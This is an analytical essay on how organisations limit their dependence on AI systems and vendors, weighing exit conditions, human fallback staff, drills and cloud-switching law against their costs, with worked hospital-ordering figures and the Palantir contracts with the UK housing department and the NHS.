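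A reviewer who used an AI system to assess plans would also come to depend on it. Suppose a team can assess 40 plans a month with the system and only 5 by hand. If the system became unavailable for two months, 70 plans would go unreviewed, and the people waiting for them would press the team to approve plans without a proper review. The vendor could expect the team to accept a higher fee, or to review the vendor's other products less strictly, to avoid losing the system.

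The six steps apply to the review team as well. The team could assess five plans a month by hand and compare the results with the system's. This would keep the reviewers in practice and might reveal users whom the system had missed. But those five reviews would fill all the time the team used to have for reviewing, so it would need extra staff to use the AI system as well. A manager looking for savings would notice that the system could also do the five manual reviews.

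## Conditions that limit dependence, and what they cost

No reviewer will foresee every dependency, so it makes sense to approve plans on conditions that still help when a forecast is wrong. If the hospitals keep enough practised buyers, they can order urgent medicines by hand whether they lose the agent to an outage, a fee dispute or a government order. A reviewer could require any of the following:

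| Condition | What it reduces | How it can fail | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum exit time | How long a loss lasts | The estimate comes from people who have never tried to leave | Keeping a substitute certified and ready |
| Second supplier in use | The cost of switching to a rival | Both suppliers rely on one cloud company or obey one government | A second fee, security review and set of connections |
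| Human fallback | The loss if all such AI systems stop | Staff lose practice, or a budget round removes them | Salaries |
| Regular drills with the system off | Decay that nobody has noticed | The drill is too short or falls on a quiet day | Delayed work |
| Portable data and workflows | Rebuilding after a move | The exported files are useless in another system | Documentation, and giving up features that only one vendor offers |
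| Adoption in stages | The number of users who lose the system at once | Each stage follows the last automatically | Later benefits |
| Expiry date | Renewal by default | Nobody has prepared an alternative in time | A new comparison or tender each time |

With six buyers and two weeks of stock, the hospitals have 9,600 fewer unfilled order lines for each week they cut from the ten-week exit time. If they had already certified a substitute and could switch to it within two weeks, their stock would cover the whole gap. An extra week of stock would also prevent 9,600 unfilled lines, but medicines take up space and expire.

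A second supplier helps only if it can keep running through whatever stopped the first. The software blog Tech Trenches notes that two American model vendors answer to the same Commerce Department, so an order like the one that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 could cut off both. The second supplier also needs spare capacity. If it handles 2 percent of the hospitals' orders, the hospitals know its connections work, but not whether it could take on the other 98 percent, especially if other regions turn to it on the same morning.

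### The price of keeping buyers

Suppose 40 percent of the hospitals' 12,000 weekly order lines, or 4,800, are critical. Twelve buyers can place them at 400 lines each. The hospitals would keep six buyers anyway, so the condition costs six additional salaries. The agent then saves 18 posts instead of 24, and the hospitals give up a quarter of the staff savings.

If the agent stopped, the hospitals would have these unfilled lines over the eight weeks after their stock ran out:

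| Buyers kept | Extra salaries | Critical lines unfilled | Other lines unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 19,200 | 57,600 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | 57,600 |
| 24 | 18 | 0 | 19,200 |

Twelve buyers are enough to protect the urgent medicines, but the hospitals would still be far above their limit of 20,000 unfilled lines. Meeting that limit takes 24 buyers, so the agent saves only six posts. The hospitals might have done better to set a separate limit for critical lines at the start. Relaxing the limit after seeing how many buyers it requires would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

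Twelve is also the minimum. If a tenth of the buyers are ill or on holiday at any time, the hospitals need 14, and if the buyers are out of practice and work at half speed, they need 24. Practice is cheaper than extra staff. If each of the 12 orders by hand one day a week, together they place 960 lines a week, or 8 percent of the total, and have four days left for other work, such as checking the agent's unusual orders. The condition should therefore specify how many lines the buyers place by hand as well as how many buyers there are, because the hospitals could otherwise comply by employing 12 buyers who no longer know how to order.

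### Drills and stages

On a normal working day, the hospitals order 2,400 lines, 960 of them critical. If they switched the agent off for one day each quarter, 12 buyers could place all the critical lines, and the other 1,440 would wait until the next morning.

Such a short drill is easy to run but reveals little, because stock covers any mistakes, suppliers still have last week's forecast, and everyone knows the agent will be back tomorrow. Running one hospital without the agent for a week at a busy time of year would be a harder test, and the other 11 hospitals could help if it went badly.

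When the fallback is another system, Tech Trenches counts a drill only if engineers restore representative data and the substitute passes the same tests as the original. Software can fail without an error message. For example, if a hospital used a new embedding model to search an index that the old one had built, the results would look plausible but be meaningless.

Adopting the agent in stages limits how many hospitals can lose it at once, and the hospitals still waiting can lend their buyers to those that do. If two hospitals start and ten wait a year, the ten lose a total of ten hospital-years of benefit. A short pilot can also mislead, because the first hospitals still have their buyers. They might manage easily without the agent in month 3 but struggle in month 18. The reviewer should therefore make each new stage depend on the state of the fallback as well as on how well the agent orders.

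### A legal right to leave

The EU Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since 12 September 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a provider cannot demand more than two months' notice, and the right also covers older contracts, whatever minimum term the customer agreed to. A transition period of up to 30 days follows. The provider can extend it to a maximum of seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible, but must justify this within 14 working days, and the contract stays in force meanwhile, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Switching can therefore take about three months, or up to nine if the provider extends the transition.

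According to cloudmagazin (2026), providers may charge customers no more than the direct costs of a switch until 12 January 2027, and after that they may not charge for switching at all. They can still charge a penalty for ending a contract early if they disclosed it before the customer signed.

The Act would probably cover an ordering agent that a vendor sells as cloud software in the EU. But it mainly limits how far the vendor can obstruct a move, so it would not shorten the ten weeks of certification or bring back any buyers. According to HLC's *Cloud and Edge Computing Services*, a guide to the contract requirements, providers also don't have to export material protected as intellectual property or trade secrets. A vendor might claim that this exception covers the agent's record of which substitutes each ward accepts.

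Britain has relied on voluntary promises instead. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that less than 1 percent of customers change cloud provider each year. Customers must pay to move their data out, and the services differ so much that staff who know one cannot easily run another. Many customers think switching would not be worthwhile.

Some of them may be satisfied, since customers also told the CMA that providers offered quality and innovation. But the CMA concluded that the barriers lock customers into their first choice. It calculated that British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5 percent too high, though this was an illustration and not an estimate of the actual excess.

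The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigations that could lead to binding rules for Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The law firm Macfarlanes reports that on 31 March 2026 the board decided not to pursue these investigations for the time being. According to Steptoe, the board accepted commitments from both companies to lower their fees for moving data out, make switching easier and make their services work better with other clouds.

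The phone industry has a longer record of what happens when leaving becomes easier. Until 1993, American businesses lost their toll-free numbers if they changed carriers. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007), the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T charged less for toll-free service once customers could keep their numbers when they switched. Minjung Park's *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) found that American mobile prices also fell after mobile customers gained the same ability, by about 1 percent for the smallest plans and nearly 7 percent for the largest.

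How quickly people can switch also seems to matter. *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Sean Lyons, 2006) compared countries and found more switching and lower prices where moving a number to a new carrier took five days or less, but no clear effect where it took longer.

These studies support rules that lower switching costs, but phone companies sell nearly the same service, and customers who can keep their numbers avoid much of the trouble of switching. A hospital replacing an AI agent would still have to certify the new agent and retrain its staff, even if it could export all its data in an afternoon.

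### How the British government replaced a refugee housing system

In March 2022, the British government launched Homes for Ukraine, which matched refugees with hosts. Palantir offered to run the data system free for six months, waiving £3.5 million in fees, and had it working within nine days, as Tech Monitor reports. The housing department then paid £4.5 million for another 12 months, saying it had lacked the time and resources to develop its own system while setting up Palantir's.

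In early 2023, the department looked into moving to another platform. It decided against this because of a new supplier's start-up costs and the risks of delay and poor quality, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Homes for Ukraine scheme*. That September, it extended the contract by 12 months for £5.5 million.

The prices alone don't show that Palantir exploited the department. The waived fees were equivalent to £7 million a year, more than either later contract, although the first six months presumably included much of the set-up work.

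The department began building its own system in the summer of 2024 and left its supplier in September 2025. MHCLG Digital's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026), the department's own assessment of the project, reports savings of millions of pounds a year. The team had less than a year to build the system and move three years of data, so it included only the features that users needed on the first day. It moved the data in phases to allow repeated checks, and held sessions over the summer to prepare local authorities.

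The department was probably locked in for a time. It stayed in 2023 largely because of the cost and risk of switching, and the later savings suggest that it might not have chosen the same system if it had been starting fresh. It got out by spending a year on a replacement while the old system kept running. According to Tech Trenches, Palantir takes the move as proof that there was no lock-in, but a successful exit shows only that lock-in was not permanent.

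### Why the NHS did not use its break clause

Palantir also leads the group that provides the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects data across health organisations in England. The contract began in March 2024 and is worth up to £330 million over seven years. NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists safeguards that resemble most of the conditions a reviewer might impose:

- The NHS committed itself to only three years at first, with options to extend.
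- It can export its data at any time, and the contract sets terms for moving to another supplier.
- NHS staff develop and maintain many of the national products.
- Other suppliers can offer applications for the platform.
- Tests each year check that services can recover from an outage.

Some of these limit dependence less than they appear to. The other suppliers' applications are for the same platform, which uses Palantir's Foundry software, so they cannot replace it. Being able to recover from an outage also does not mean being able to leave a supplier.

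The first three years of Palantir's contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform end in March 2027, and NHS England had to give notice by December 2026 to leave then (Powell, 2026, *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). Two parliamentary committees recommended leaving. But ministers concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*, and in November they extended the contract to March 2029.

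The health minister James Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The government expects a tender for the next contract to take 18 months, so it would have had to start one by September 2025 to have a new supplier under contract by March 2027.

The campaign group Foxglove argues that ministers could have left anyway. Hegarty (2026) writes in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends. Two years of support from March 2027 would end in March 2029, the same month as the extension. If Foxglove is right about the contract, the NHS could have had a similar period of support while committing itself to leave. Its hospitals might have received fewer improvements in the meantime, since a departing supplier has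 little reason to invest.

The new date may have the same weakness. The government plans to start the tender in the second half of 2027. The tender would then finish between January and June 2029, leaving at most about three months to move to a new system before the contract expires. The original contract allows two further one-year extensions, to March 2031. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. If it does, it will be the only bidder the NHS could choose without switching systems.

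Ministers may have agreed to the extension partly because they thought the platform worth keeping, and not only because of dependence. NHS England counted 139 hospital trusts as live on the platform in June 2026, but The Week cites a report that 52 of them used none of its applications. Those trusts would lose little if Palantir left.

An expiry date can fail more completely when a customer no longer feels able to invite competing bids. According to a third-hand account from europeanpowell in *One end date is not an exit*, a grid operator gave Palantir a contract without a competition because the operator's critical processes relied too heavily on the company. A reviewer who sets an expiry date should therefore also set an earlier date for starting the search, allowing time for both the tender and the move.

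### When dependence is worth accepting

Strict limits can remove part of what makes a system useful. For example, buyers working by hand could not meet the wards' later ordering deadline, so the hospitals would have to give it up if they were required to be able to return to manual ordering overnight with no loss of service. Vendors may also invest less, because one that could lose a customer within three months has less reason to spend a year fitting its system to that customer's wards.

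Duplicate systems also create new ways to fail. In October 2025, redundant copies of one program interfered with one another and caused the AWS outage. Two ordering agents working from the same stock records could both detect a shortage and place duplicate orders for the same medicine.

Refusing a useful dependency can do more harm than accepting it. According to Tech Trenches, Microsoft helped move 16 of Ukraine's 17 ministries to the cloud after Russia's invasion. In September 2026, Russian strikes hit 14 data centre and network operators in 12 days and destroyed the site of one company, MiroHost. Its founder said that about 95 percent of its customers ran their systems outside Ukraine and never noticed the loss.

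Moving to the cloud made Ukraine dependent on American companies and on the government they answer to. In October, Ukrainian forces' satellite terminals began losing their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour, and American officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting accounts of who had ordered the limit. The author still thinks the move was right, because servers in Ukraine would have been targets.

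The case for accepting a dependency is weaker if nobody can show the benefit. Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026) reports that the head of Palantir's British business said using the clause would "harm patient care". But in July 2026, according to The Week, the Office for Statistics Regulation found too little evidence that the platform itself had caused the improvements NHS England credited to it.

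The bargaining model gives a rough way to weigh a condition against its cost. In the later stage of the earlier example, a hospital scores 130 with the agent and 70 after losing it. Suppose that keeping buyers in practice costs it 6 points a year, whether or not the agent is running, and that the other figures are as before:

| Situation | No buyers kept in practice | Buyers kept in practice |
|---|---|---|
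| Agent running at the old fee | 130 | 124 |
| Agent running after the operator bargains for more | 105 | 109 |
| Only this agent removed | 70 | 84 |
| All such agents removed | 45 | 84 |

If the only risk is losing this agent by accident, the buyers are worth their cost when the yearly chance of that exceeds 30 percent. If the risk is losing all such agents, the threshold is about 13 percent. But if the operator uses its bargaining power, the buyers pay for themselves even if the agent never stops working, because they reduce the fee increase from 25 to 15.

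A hospital with a reliable agent and a fee fixed for many years could reasonably decide not to keep its buyers on staff. A regulator might still want the hospital to keep them, because the hospital would then have less reason to oppose a safety suspension of the agent.
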